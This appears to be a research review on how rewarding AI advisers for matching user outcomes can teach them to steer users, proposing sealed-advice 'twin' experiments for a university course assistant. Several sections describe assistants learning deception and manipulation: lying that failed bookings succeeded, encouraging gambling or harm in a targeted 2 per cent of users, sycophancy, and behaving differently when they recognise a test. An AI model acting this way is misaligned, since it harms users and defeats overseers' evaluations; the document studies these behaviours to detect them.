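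Sigerson and colleagues add that counting the outcome early works less well for infrequent, one-time events such as travel bookings, so companies need other signs of what customers intend to do. Graduation is also a one-time event. A university could use attendance in week three as an early sign, but an assistant rewarded for attendance might learn to get students into lectures that week without making them any more likely to graduate. Above all, the participants recommended running at least a few long experiments, because only these can show whether an early measurement predicts the later outcome. For the student assistant, that would mean keeping some students' advice sealed and following both groups until they graduate or leave.

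## Experiments on people given AI predictions or advice

Trials that follow people for years are rare, so most of the evidence about influence comes from short experiments with small sums of money. In some, people learn that an AI has predicted what they will do, and in others, an AI advises them before they choose.

### Choosing under a prediction

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. Participants choose without knowing the prediction, which is already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. But people who believe the AI can foresee their choice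 may expect $3 if they take only Box B and $1 if they take both.

The "AI" did not actually predict individual choices. In the first study, its prediction was that everyone would take one box. Of the 100 people who heard that an AI had predicted their choice, 41 took only Box B, compared with 26 of the 100 who heard that a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, with 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent took only Box B with an AI, compared with 15 per cent with a random generator. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no detectable difference.

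Knowing that a prediction existed was therefore enough to change people's choices, even though they hadn't seen it. This kind of influence can raise or lower accuracy. In the first study, it raised the match rate of a constant "one box" prediction from 26 to 41 per cent, but would have lowered that of a constant "both boxes" prediction from 74 to 59 per cent.

Belief in the AI's accuracy does not fully explain the effect. Someone who treats their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted does better by taking one box only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time (3*p* > 1 + 3(1 − *p*), where *p* is its accuracy). Participants in the second study put its accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they saw their choice as linked to the prediction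 at all.

Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In the third study, 303 people faced hypothetical decisions. In one, they chose whether to attend a job interview when another company had already decided whether to hire them, based on a prediction of whether they would look elsewhere. People gave up the extra option, such as the interview, in 27 per cent of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37 per cent when a human expert had, and 11 per cent when there was no prediction.

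### Self-fulfilling prediction or learning what pays

In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game for five rounds and learned the prediction and their winnings after each round. The AI predicted that a randomly chosen half of them would choose one box and that the rest would choose both. The share of choices that matched its predictions rose from 50.7 per cent in the first round to 59.2 per cent in the last, although its predictions never changed.

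Chance decided which prediction each person got, so the predictions contained no foresight, and about half would have come true without influence. The extra 9 points in the last round are therefore evidence of influence. Naito and Shirado describe the rise as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but participants may have learned which choice paid. The table shows what each choice paid, with final match rates calculated from the published figures.

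| The AI always predicts | Taking one box pays | Taking both pays | Match rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $3 | $4 | About 49% |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 | About 69% |

When the AI always predicted both boxes, anyone who took one box won nothing and had an obvious reason to switch. The match rate rose significantly only in this group. When the AI always predicted one box, people who took one box won $3 each time and had less reason to experiment.

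If people had been drawn towards whatever the AI predicted, more of those in the one-box group should have started taking one box, but they did not. This favours the simpler explanation but does not prove it, because taking both boxes paid $1 more in that group too, which could have cancelled out a pull towards the prediction.

The study had no control group to test whether the payouts alone could explain the rise in people taking both boxes. Such a group could play five rounds against a machine that makes no predictions and always leaves Box B empty, to see whether they switch to taking both boxes just as quickly. Naito and Shirado left out a random generator because it could not convey a consistent expectation about future behaviour without deceiving participants.

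The researchers compared the 30.6 per cent of people who still took one box after five rounds of "both boxes" predictions with the 15.3 per cent who took one box under the random generator in the second study. But the people in the second study chose only once, so they had no chance to learn. The comparison suggests that part of the AI label's initial effect survived repeated feedback. It does not support the self-fulfilling explanation, because the people who still took one box were making the AI's prediction wrong.

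The predictions influenced the outcome under either explanation, because they determined the prize. The study doesn't show whether predictions would have had the same effect if no money had depended on them. This matters for the student assistant, because predicting that a student will drop a course doesn't usually change what the student would gain by staying.

Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed close to 58 per cent, but estimates rose by about 1 point per round among people for whom the AI always predicted both boxes and fell by slightly more among the others. So people who had made the AI right by switching gave it more credit for predicting them.

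### Predictions of generosity

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, used a working model to generate a prediction for every participant, including those who never saw theirs. In their experiment, 754 people from Britain and the United States decided how much of £2 to give to a stranger. The model was trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier experiments. It used characteristics such as age, income and religion to predict whether someone would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half.

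Seeing the prediction did not significantly change how far people's gifts fell outside the predicted range. It did lower the average gift, from 35.8 per cent of the money when the prediction was hidden to 31.5 per cent when people saw it. Many people apparently gave less while staying within their range. Among those whose gifts matched the prediction, the average fell from 46.8 to 41.4 per cent. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall fall because it selects people by what they did after seeing the prediction, but it illustrates how a broad forecast can remain correct while people's behaviour changes.

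The model probably had little foresight. It was right 62 per cent of the time in tests, but about 70 per cent of the earlier gifts fell in the middle of the three ranges, so always predicting that range would have been more accurate. Participants heard that the model's accuracy was 85 per cent better than a random guess among the ranges.

In the experiment, the reason given for withholding a prediction may also have mattered. Some participants learned that a human expert had found the tool unhelpful and decided not to show them their prediction. They gave about 29 per cent, nearly 7 percentage points less than people who heard only that they would not receive one. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a university should explain sealed advice in neutral terms, because students might behave differently if they thought their advice had failed a quality check.

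### Scores that contradict people's habits

Bauer and Gill found that people shifted their behaviour towards predictions about themselves. In their game, an investor can hand 10 units of money to a borrower, who receives 30 and may return any amount. A machine learning model used survey answers to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10 units. Of the 566 borrowers, one group played without hearing about any prediction. The others said what they would return under each possible prediction before learning which one they had received, so the researchers could study wrong predictions without lying to anyone.

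Borrowers who did not hear of any prediction returned 12.2 units on average. When both the borrower and the investor had seen the prediction, borrowers returned 13.5 units if it said "more than 10" and 9.1 if it said "10 or less". These changes came mainly from predictions that contradicted borrowers' answers to a separate question about returning favours. Borrowers who valued returning favours cut their repayments from 13.7 to 9.5 units after a low prediction, and the others raised theirs from 9.4 to 12.5 after a high one. Predictions that agreed with the borrower's answer had no significant effect.

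The survey question separated the two kinds of borrower only roughly, since it correctly classified the behaviour of 63 per cent of people who heard no prediction. Asking each person to respond to both predictions may also have encouraged them to give different answers.

Part of the effect depended on what borrowers thought the investor knew. Borrowers returned 9.1 units when the investor had seen the low prediction and 10.5 when the investor had not. Bauer and Gill suggest that when an investor ignored a bad score, some borrowers inferred that the investor expected little and used this as an excuse to keep more. When the low prediction came from human experts, borrowers returned 12.0 units, perhaps because ignoring an expert looked like trust.

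The model was 19.4 per cent more accurate when borrower and investor both knew the prediction than when neither did. If this is a relative increase on the model's accuracy of 63 per cent in earlier tests, disclosure added about 12 percentage points to the match rate. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring H1 − H0. A lender who checked only the disclosed predictions would have attributed those points to the model's foresight.

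### What following advice meant in the UK trial

The largest of these experiments tested advice on real problems. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues ran it for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and reported it in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Each of the 2,302 participants, who were broadly representative of the British population, talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

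Participants first chose health, careers or relationships as a subject. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. In eight groups, GPT-4o discussed participants' problems with them. Its instructions varied in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether they included the participant's background and survey answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about hobbies or interests.

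Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of people in the first eight groups reported that they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the control group. The researchers did not observe what participants actually did. The control group also received advice, because its conversations about hobbies contained about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The 16-point difference therefore compares advice about personal problems with advice about hobbies, and does not show how many people would have done the same things without any advice. For example, someone who already intended to see a doctor would count as having followed GPT-4o's advice to see one.

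Giving GPT-4o personal information raised the rate at which people reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Because the researchers assigned this feature at random, the increase is probably a real effect on what people reported. But it could have come from influence, if the information helped GPT-4o argue more persuasively, or from foresight, if it helped GPT-4o recommend things that people were already likely to do.

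People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference on the study's combined well-being score was −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04, and well-being in both groups had returned to roughly where it started. The trial had no group without a conversation, so it cannot show how either kind of chat compares with none.

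Well-being improved more among people who followed the advice than among those who didn't, but this was just as true when the advice was about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. The same problem arose with the patients who faithfully took their placebo.

### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and these were the books the AI was meant to promote. Sponsorship was therefore unrelated to what a reader would like, so the choice of which books to promote involved no foresight. Readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per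 cent of the time.

| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranks sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide the fact | 40.7% |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because only the chatbot's instructions differed. Telling it to persuade readers raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. By Tian and Pearl's lower limit, at least 56 per cent of the sponsored choices in the third row would not have happened if the chatbot had only listed those books first. The results were similar for all five language models the researchers tested.

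The warning and labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced persuasion by about 20 points but also made the persuasion harder to notice. With that instruction, 15 per cent of readers reported any bias, compared with 22 per cent when the chatbot persuaded without it.

This is close to steering, because the chatbot's instructions served a sponsor, but the researchers found no clear harm to readers. At the end, readers could exchange their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by 1 point in the search group. A random fifth of a large catalogue contains many good books, so the chatbot could often promote one that suited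 the reader. An assistant with only two options to recommend, such as staying or dropping, is less able to choose one that both improves its own score and serves the user.

### Advice that changed little

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that advice had no detectable effect on people's choices in an experiment on charitable giving (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*). They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. About a quarter of the 572 participants served as advisers.

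Donations averaged £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. The published figures imply that AI advice could have lowered the average donation by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1.

People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, so high ratings do not show that advice changed a decision. The AI may have had so little effect because it affirmed what the person planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human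 advisers' suggestions. The researchers conclude that the AI accommodated the other person's point of view.

### When influence appears

In these experiments, people moved most clearly towards a prediction or recommendation when it differed from what they would otherwise have done. Readers had no particular reason to prefer sponsored books until a chatbot promoted them, and borrowers changed their repayments mainly when a score contradicted their habits. ChatGPT-5.5 mostly agreed with people's plans, so its advice had little to change. Maier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a human or an AI had written it.

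This explanation is plausible but not established, because the experiments differed in many other ways. For example, readers choosing among unfamiliar books probably had weaker preferences than people deciding how much of £97 to give away. The pattern also doesn't explain every effect. In the first box studies, people changed their behaviour without knowing what the AI had predicted, and Gorny and colleagues' participants gave less without moving clearly towards or away from their predicted range.

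An assistant rewarded for matching outcomes could therefore score well by pushing users towards its recommendation or by agreeing with what they already planned. If a student says "I'm going to drop statistics" and the assistant recommends dropping it, the recommendation will probably match what the student does, whether or not the student sees it. A sealed test would count this as foresight, although the assistant learned the answer from the student and added nothing useful.

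None of the experiments measured the sealed and shown match rates of an assistant in ordinary use. The table shows what each one had.

| Experiment | Source of the prediction or advice | Sealed for a comparison group? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito and Shirado | Fixed predictions with an AI label | No | Boxes taken |
| Gorny and colleagues | Model using personal characteristics | Yes | Money given |
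| Bauer and Gill | Model using survey answers | Yes | Money returned |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | Participants' reports |
| Salvi and colleagues | Five language models with instructions to promote books | No, but random sponsorship gives a baseline | Book chosen |
| Maier and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | No | Planned donation |

The two experiments with sealed predictions used simple models built for a game. The three with conversational assistants did not record what the assistant would have recommended to people who never received its advice, so they provide no H0.

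Asking the assistant for a recommendation about each person in the control group isn't enough to fill this gap. In the donation experiment, the assistant would probably have answered "give all £97" every time, which is very different from what it suggested in conversation. Almost nobody would have matched that recommendation, and the low H0 would have made the influence of the real advice look very large. The university might seal advice based only on a student's first message and record, but this could have the same problem if the assistant normally adapts its recommendation during the conversation.

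Sealing only the recommendation at the end of a full conversation would avoid this problem, but the influence of the assistant's earlier questions and remarks would then count as foresight. Measuring that influence would require adding a group that has no conversation with the assistant.

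## Tests on assistants and other systems trained by reward

The assistants in those experiments did not learn from what people chose. To find out whether rewarding accuracy teaches a system to influence outcomes, researchers have to train one on that reward and see how it becomes more accurate, which the simplest tests do without human participants.

### Making the target easier to predict

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tasks in which a system can lower its error either by predicting well or by changing what it has to predict. In one task, a program predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected error in that round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The table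 shows the average squared error per round, assuming both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1.

| Prediction for the second number | Error on the first | Error on the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A program that predicts just above 0.5 forecasts the second number worse than before. Its total error still falls by more than a third because the first number no longer varies.

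The programs did not learn this trick through ordinary training. Ordinary training adjusts the predictions after each round to reduce that round's error, but the benefit of predicting more than 0.5 arrives one round later, so the adjustments push the second prediction back towards zero. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of the program at the same time and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 has a low error, so it is kept and copied. With large populations, the programs often learned the trick, although the researchers had not changed how they measured error.

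An outer loop is not always necessary. In another task, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gives it half a point more now but a full point less in the next round. An agent trained to maximise only the current round's reward should always defect. But with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, the agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperating tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated before, and Q-learning credited that reward to the current move instead of the previous one.

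The proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the task after every round, so that another learner benefits from what it did. In the small tasks, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although agents in one arrangement still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping did not work well on a simulated news site, where showing an article made readers more interested in its topic and could attract readers or drive them away. On that site, the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner but also made it change readers' interests more.

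The student assistant could learn influence without an outer loop, because its advice affects the same choice that determines its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore rewards a persuasive message whenever the student follows it. Context swapping would not prevent this, because the benefit never passes to another assistant. Developers may still add an outer loop by trying several versions of an assistant on users and releasing the one with the best results.

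A toy experiment in *Joint Scoring Rules* is closer to advice. A predictor forecasts the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user tends to choose the action with the best forecast. Training scores the predictor's forecast for the chosen action and takes into account how its forecasts affect the choice. The predictor became very accurate about the actions users chose, more accurate than predictors trained in other ways. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and users' outcomes stopped improving when it fell. The predictor had learned to steer users towards actions with predictable results.

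The paper's remedy is to reward each of two predictors with its own accuracy minus the other's. If one steers the user towards an easy case, both become more accurate, so neither gains reward. With this reward, users' results kept improving, and steering that a predictor had already learned was removed. These results are encouraging but come from an artificial setting.

### Simulated users who act on advice

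Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language assistant whose advice changed what simulated users did. In their action-advice setting, a user is considering something risky, such as playing online bingo to relax after work. The eight topics include gambling, smoking and neglecting medication. After the assistant replies, GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, estimates how likely the user is to go ahead. The program draws the user's action at random according to that estimate and adds it to the conversation. GPT-4o-mini then rates the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. Users who take the risk have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.

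The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round of training, they collected new conversations and treated the best-rated sixteenth as if users had given a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make the model more likely to give replies like the good examples and less likely to give replies like the bad ones. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

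Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks of the risky action, and the share of simulated users who took it rose greatly. The rise must have come from influence rather than better prediction, because the same kinds of users asked the same kinds of questions before and after training. However, the assistant's reward was a rating and did not depend on whether the user's action matched a recommendation, so the experiment cannot show how much foresight and how much influence a reward for such matches would produce.

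An assistant can also learn to treat a small minority of users differently. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or violent urges and rated a single reply. The researchers made 2 per cent of users likely to reward replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and added background notes suggesting that these users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The trained assistant encouraged the harmful behaviour in these users and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. The effect did not depend on describing the users in that particular way. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the assistant scored about the same as before training.

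Adding safety examples did little to prevent such behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it did make the models look safer on benchmarks. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. One assistant, whose trip-booking tool always failed, had learned to tell users that their bookings had succeeded. With the filter it stopped lying, but it learned to talk users out of their trips before they could find out that the tool failed. For example, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

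Asking an assistant to explain itself may not reveal steering either. Williams and colleagues let a therapy chatbot write out private reasoning before it replied, and the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The researchers found similar harmful behaviour after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result is not limited to one model. Their settings are less realistic than ordinary use. They acknowledge that booking tools do not always fail and that harmful actions do not normally lead to better ratings. They also did not test real users, because doing so would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The experiments show, as the researchers intended, that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, but not how often it happens in commercial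 assistants, which are now much more capable than these models.

### Asking for a rating after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tried to remove one incentive to mislead by collecting ratings after simulating what happened following the advice. They tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The assistant helps a user choose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant can see the table of these facts, so a user who wants a television with 8K resolution has to ask which ones have it.

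The researchers measured how well the user did as follows:

- A user who chooses nothing scores 0.
- A user whose choice lacks the required feature scores −1.
- A user whose choice has the feature scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If the cheapest suitable television costs $400 and the customer buys a suitable one for $500, the score is 0.8.

With immediate ratings, the shopping assistant's average score fell below zero, so its customers would have done better to buy nothing. With ratings given after the outcome, the score rose above zero, and customer satisfaction rose too. For the restaurant and course assistants, immediate ratings also lowered users' scores, while ratings given after the outcome raised them.

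During training, another language model played the user. The researchers then tested two shopping assistants on 200 people, randomly assigning each person to one of them. After choosing, participants rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after choosing (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
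| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned the outcome, so an evaluator who collected only the first rating would have missed the difference between them. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and participants chose from fixed questions with prewritten answers. But the differences are large, and they show that habits a model learns from simulated users can affect real people.

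Hindsight ratings worked here partly because the important facts were fixed before the conversation began. An assistant can persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but that doesn't change the television's actual resolution. Once the evaluator sees the table, a false claim doesn't raise the rating. The assistant can still influence which television the customer buys, but the best way to get a good rating is to recommend one that suits the customer.

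There is no such table for advice about staying on a course. Whether staying turns out well depends partly on the student's confidence and effort, and the assistant's advice can change both. An assistant rated at the end of term could also do well by sending everyone to easy courses, even if some students later find that they lack a degree requirement.

This problem appeared in the action-advice experiment. Users there also rated the assistant after acting and experiencing the result, but training still taught it to push them towards harmful actions because the simulated experience was pleasant. Collecting ratings in hindsight removes the reward for raising false hopes that the outcome will expose, but it still rewards the assistant for steering people towards whatever they will rate highly when asked.

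### What live comparisons can miss

OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on real users before releasing it in April 2025. Small A/B tests compared the behaviour of people given the update with that of people who had the old version. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version.

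A larger A/B test with the same measures might only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. The update had trained the model partly on users' approval, and the test measured approval again without measuring whether people made better decisions. The company has since said that it will block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

A live test can also mislead because users change what they ask. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) describes two models that draft emails. Both write a usable routine email 90 per cent of the time. For difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the new one 70 per cent. But the new model's routine emails are so good that most users trust it with a difficult one next. On the second request, it therefore succeeds only 72 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the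 old model. A company that compared only overall success rates would keep the old model, even though it is worse.

Li shows when this kind of reversal is impossible. The company measures the new model's advantage on the requests that users now send to the old one. It then multiplies the share of requests that would change by the gap between the new model's best and worst success rates. If the advantage is at least as large as this product, the two methods must favour the same model. In the example, the advantage is 4.4 percentage points on the second request, but 78 per cent of requests change and the gap is 20 points. The product is 15.6 points, so the live test can reverse the ranking.

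The same mechanism can make an assistant look better than it is, because steering users towards easier requests can raise its success rate. If the student assistant annoyed undecided students until they stopped asking for advice, its match rate would rise without it getting better at foresight or changing anyone's decision about a course. Li recommends reporting what users ask as well as how well the model does on each kind of request. The university could also test different versions of the assistant on the same stored questions.

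### Forecasters whose answers nobody reads

Models trained to forecast public events can gain foresight from outcomes alone. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used questions from the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether a tennis player would reach a quarter-final. They had two small models each produce two forecasts for every question, then trained the models to prefer the forecast closer to what had happened. On 2,300 later questions, the Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25.

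The researchers also trained copies of both models with the preferred forecasts chosen at random. These copies read the same news and had the same amount of training, but scored 0.214 and 0.212. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning which forecasts had been right. As with the news forecaster, none of it came from influence, because the events had already happened. But skill at forecasting elections or tennis does not show that a model can judge whether a particular student will stay on a course.

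Learning from outcomes is slow when events take months to resolve, and it can reward luck. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts at live Polymarket questions and found that those with flawed reasoning were right about as often as those without. They instead rewarded a model for how well it searched, weighed evidence and revised its estimates, as judged by another language model that did not know the outcomes. On 126 Polymarket questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.147. The original model scored 0.221, or 0.193 with the researchers' new note-keeping system.

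The reward of an adviser trained this way would not depend on what users did, so the adviser would gain nothing by getting them to follow its advice. It might instead learn to tailor its reasoning to get high ratings from the judging model. Chai and colleagues' results suggest that this need not prevent real gains in accuracy, but they trained a forecaster, not an adviser.

### A proposal for training twins

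None of these studies compares an assistant that learns from people who read its advice with one that learns from people who don't. The experiment proposed below would make that comparison.

A university starts with two identical copies of an assistant. Each student who asks whether to stay on a course or drop it goes to one of the copies at random. That copy writes a recommendation and earns a reward if the student's choice matches it. Students assigned to the first copy read its recommendation. The university seals the second copy's recommendations and gives its students a neutral page instead, so the second copy learns much as the counterfactual oracle does. Both copies learn from the same number of students by the same method.

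At regular checkpoints, the university pauses training and tests both copies on new students. After each copy has written a recommendation for every student, a random draw decides whether the student reads the first copy's advice, the second copy's or neither. The group that reads neither provides H0 for both copies and shows how many students complete their credits without advice. These invented figures show one possible result. Chance agreement is 50 per cent throughout, and 58 per cent of students complete their credits without advice.

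| | H1 | H0 | Readers who complete their credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy before training | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Copy trained on shown advice | 80% | 55% | 54% |
| Copy trained on sealed advice | 70% | 65% | 61% |

The first copy's match rate has risen by 20 percentage points, but its predictions for students who don't read its advice are no more accurate than before. This combination of a rising H1 and a flat H0 indicates that the copy has learned to influence its readers. Those readers also complete their credits less often than students who get no advice, which is strong evidence that the new influence is steering. The second copy's foresight has risen by 10 points, while its influence has stayed at 5 points.

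The second copy is necessary because influence can grow even when nothing rewards it. An assistant that understands students better may give reasons that fit their situations better, and more students may then follow its advice. If influence had risen by 20 points in both copies, the university could not attribute the rise to rewarding shown advice. In the table it rose only in the first copy. With 1,000 students in each test group, and copies that disagree on 30 per cent of students, the 20-point gap in influence would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it would be too large to put down to chance. This comparison of averages could still miss strong influence over 2 per cent of students.

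If H1 rose while H0 fell, the first copy might have switched to recommending outcomes that are easy to bring about, such as "drop", and become worse at judging students. If both rose, the copy might have gained foresight or only learned to repeat what students said they were planning to do. To tell which, the university could compare H0 with the match rate of a simple rule that always recommends whatever the student seems to prefer. It would also have to recalculate chance agreement at every checkpoint, because recommending "drop" more often changes it.

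The second copy is a control, not an example of good advice. It is rewarded for saying what students would do anyway, so if a student was about to drop a course for a bad reason, it would advise dropping it. Its reward also ignores the reasons it gives, so they could become vague or false without affecting its score. The 61 per cent in the table is therefore a possibility that the experiment would have to check. A university that wanted to use such a copy would need another way to reward helpful explanations, and using students' ratings could bring back the incentive to please them.

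An experiment on course decisions would be slow, because each deadline produces only one batch of outcomes. A pilot could instead use choices that students make within a day, such as which of two revision exercises to do first, and measure the benefit by scores on a later quiz. This would be safer and could cover many checkpoints in a term, but it might miss influence that appears only when students are anxious about an important decision.

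### Simulated students

The easiest way to start would be to run the twin experiment on simulated students. Williams and colleagues have published their code, and their program already estimates how likely a user is to act after reading the assistant's reply. Researchers could run the same simulated user again with the reply sealed, which would provide the missing H0. Repeating this many times would let them estimate each user's chance of matching the advice with and without reading it. These estimates would reveal users who defy the advice and influence concentrated in a few users, which averages hide.

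How much this would show about people depends on how realistic the simulated students are. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper on the misalignment that can emerge when language models compete for audiences, El and Zou (2025) describe training with simulated users as promising. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of simulator matters a great deal. They trained one assistant with a language model that was only prompted to play a user. The assistant's rewards from this simulator rose, but when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred it to the untrained version only 51 per cent of the time. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had itself been trained on real users' messages to the untrained version 58 per cent of the time.

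*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) explains why role-playing models are poor substitutes for people. Developers train them to be helpful assistants, so when they play users they tend to cooperate and state their requests clearly. Better assistants made worse simulated users. When the researchers replaced a role-playing model with one trained on real messages, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent, because the new simulated users were less direct about what they wanted.

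A model playing a student would probably follow advice too readily, which would make influence look easier to learn than it is. Williams and colleagues used role-playing models, so some of the persuasion their assistant learned might not work on people. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants also learned from a role-playing model, but people who used the one trained on immediate ratings still made poor choices. This may be because a false claim about a product can mislead anyone who cannot check it, whereas persuading someone to gamble depends more on their character.

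Simulators trained on real messages are more convincing, but those messages do not record what people did afterwards. A simulator could therefore write exactly like a student and still respond to advice quite differently. The university should first run a small trial with real students and check whether the simulator reproduces the measured difference between H1 and H0. If the simulated difference is 30 points and the real one is 5, even a large effect in the simulation would be weak evidence about real students.

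Researchers can also study influence on people directly when the stakes are modest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, some of which attached real consequences to participants' decisions. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much the conversations change people's beliefs and behaviour. Using both measures on the twins would strengthen the evidence about steering. If the copy trained on shown advice used more manipulative tactics as its influence grew, it would be hard to attribute that growth to better explanations.

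### Assistants that recognise a test

An assistant may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, even without a plan to deceive anyone. The therapy chatbot that encouraged only 2 per cent of its users had learned to respond to small cues about who was asking. A model could likewise respond to the tidy messages of a simulated user, giving balanced advice in the simulation while pushing real students harder.

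The proposed experiment protects against part of this problem. Each copy writes its recommendation before the draw, so it cannot be cautious in the cases that the university seals and persuasive in the ones it shows. The university would also have to keep other clues out of the conversation, such as a notice that appears only on days when it seals advice.

An assistant might still recognise that the whole trial is a test. If every test conversation took place on a special website, it could learn to be less persuasive there, and the university would underestimate its influence in normal use. The best precaution is to run the test inside the ordinary service, with real students and the usual instructions, and to seal a small random share of recommendations all year. The university could then compare the recommendations and arguments from the test period with those from other weeks. If the assistant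 recommended "drop" more often or argued more forcefully outside the test, the test results would not describe the advice most students receive.
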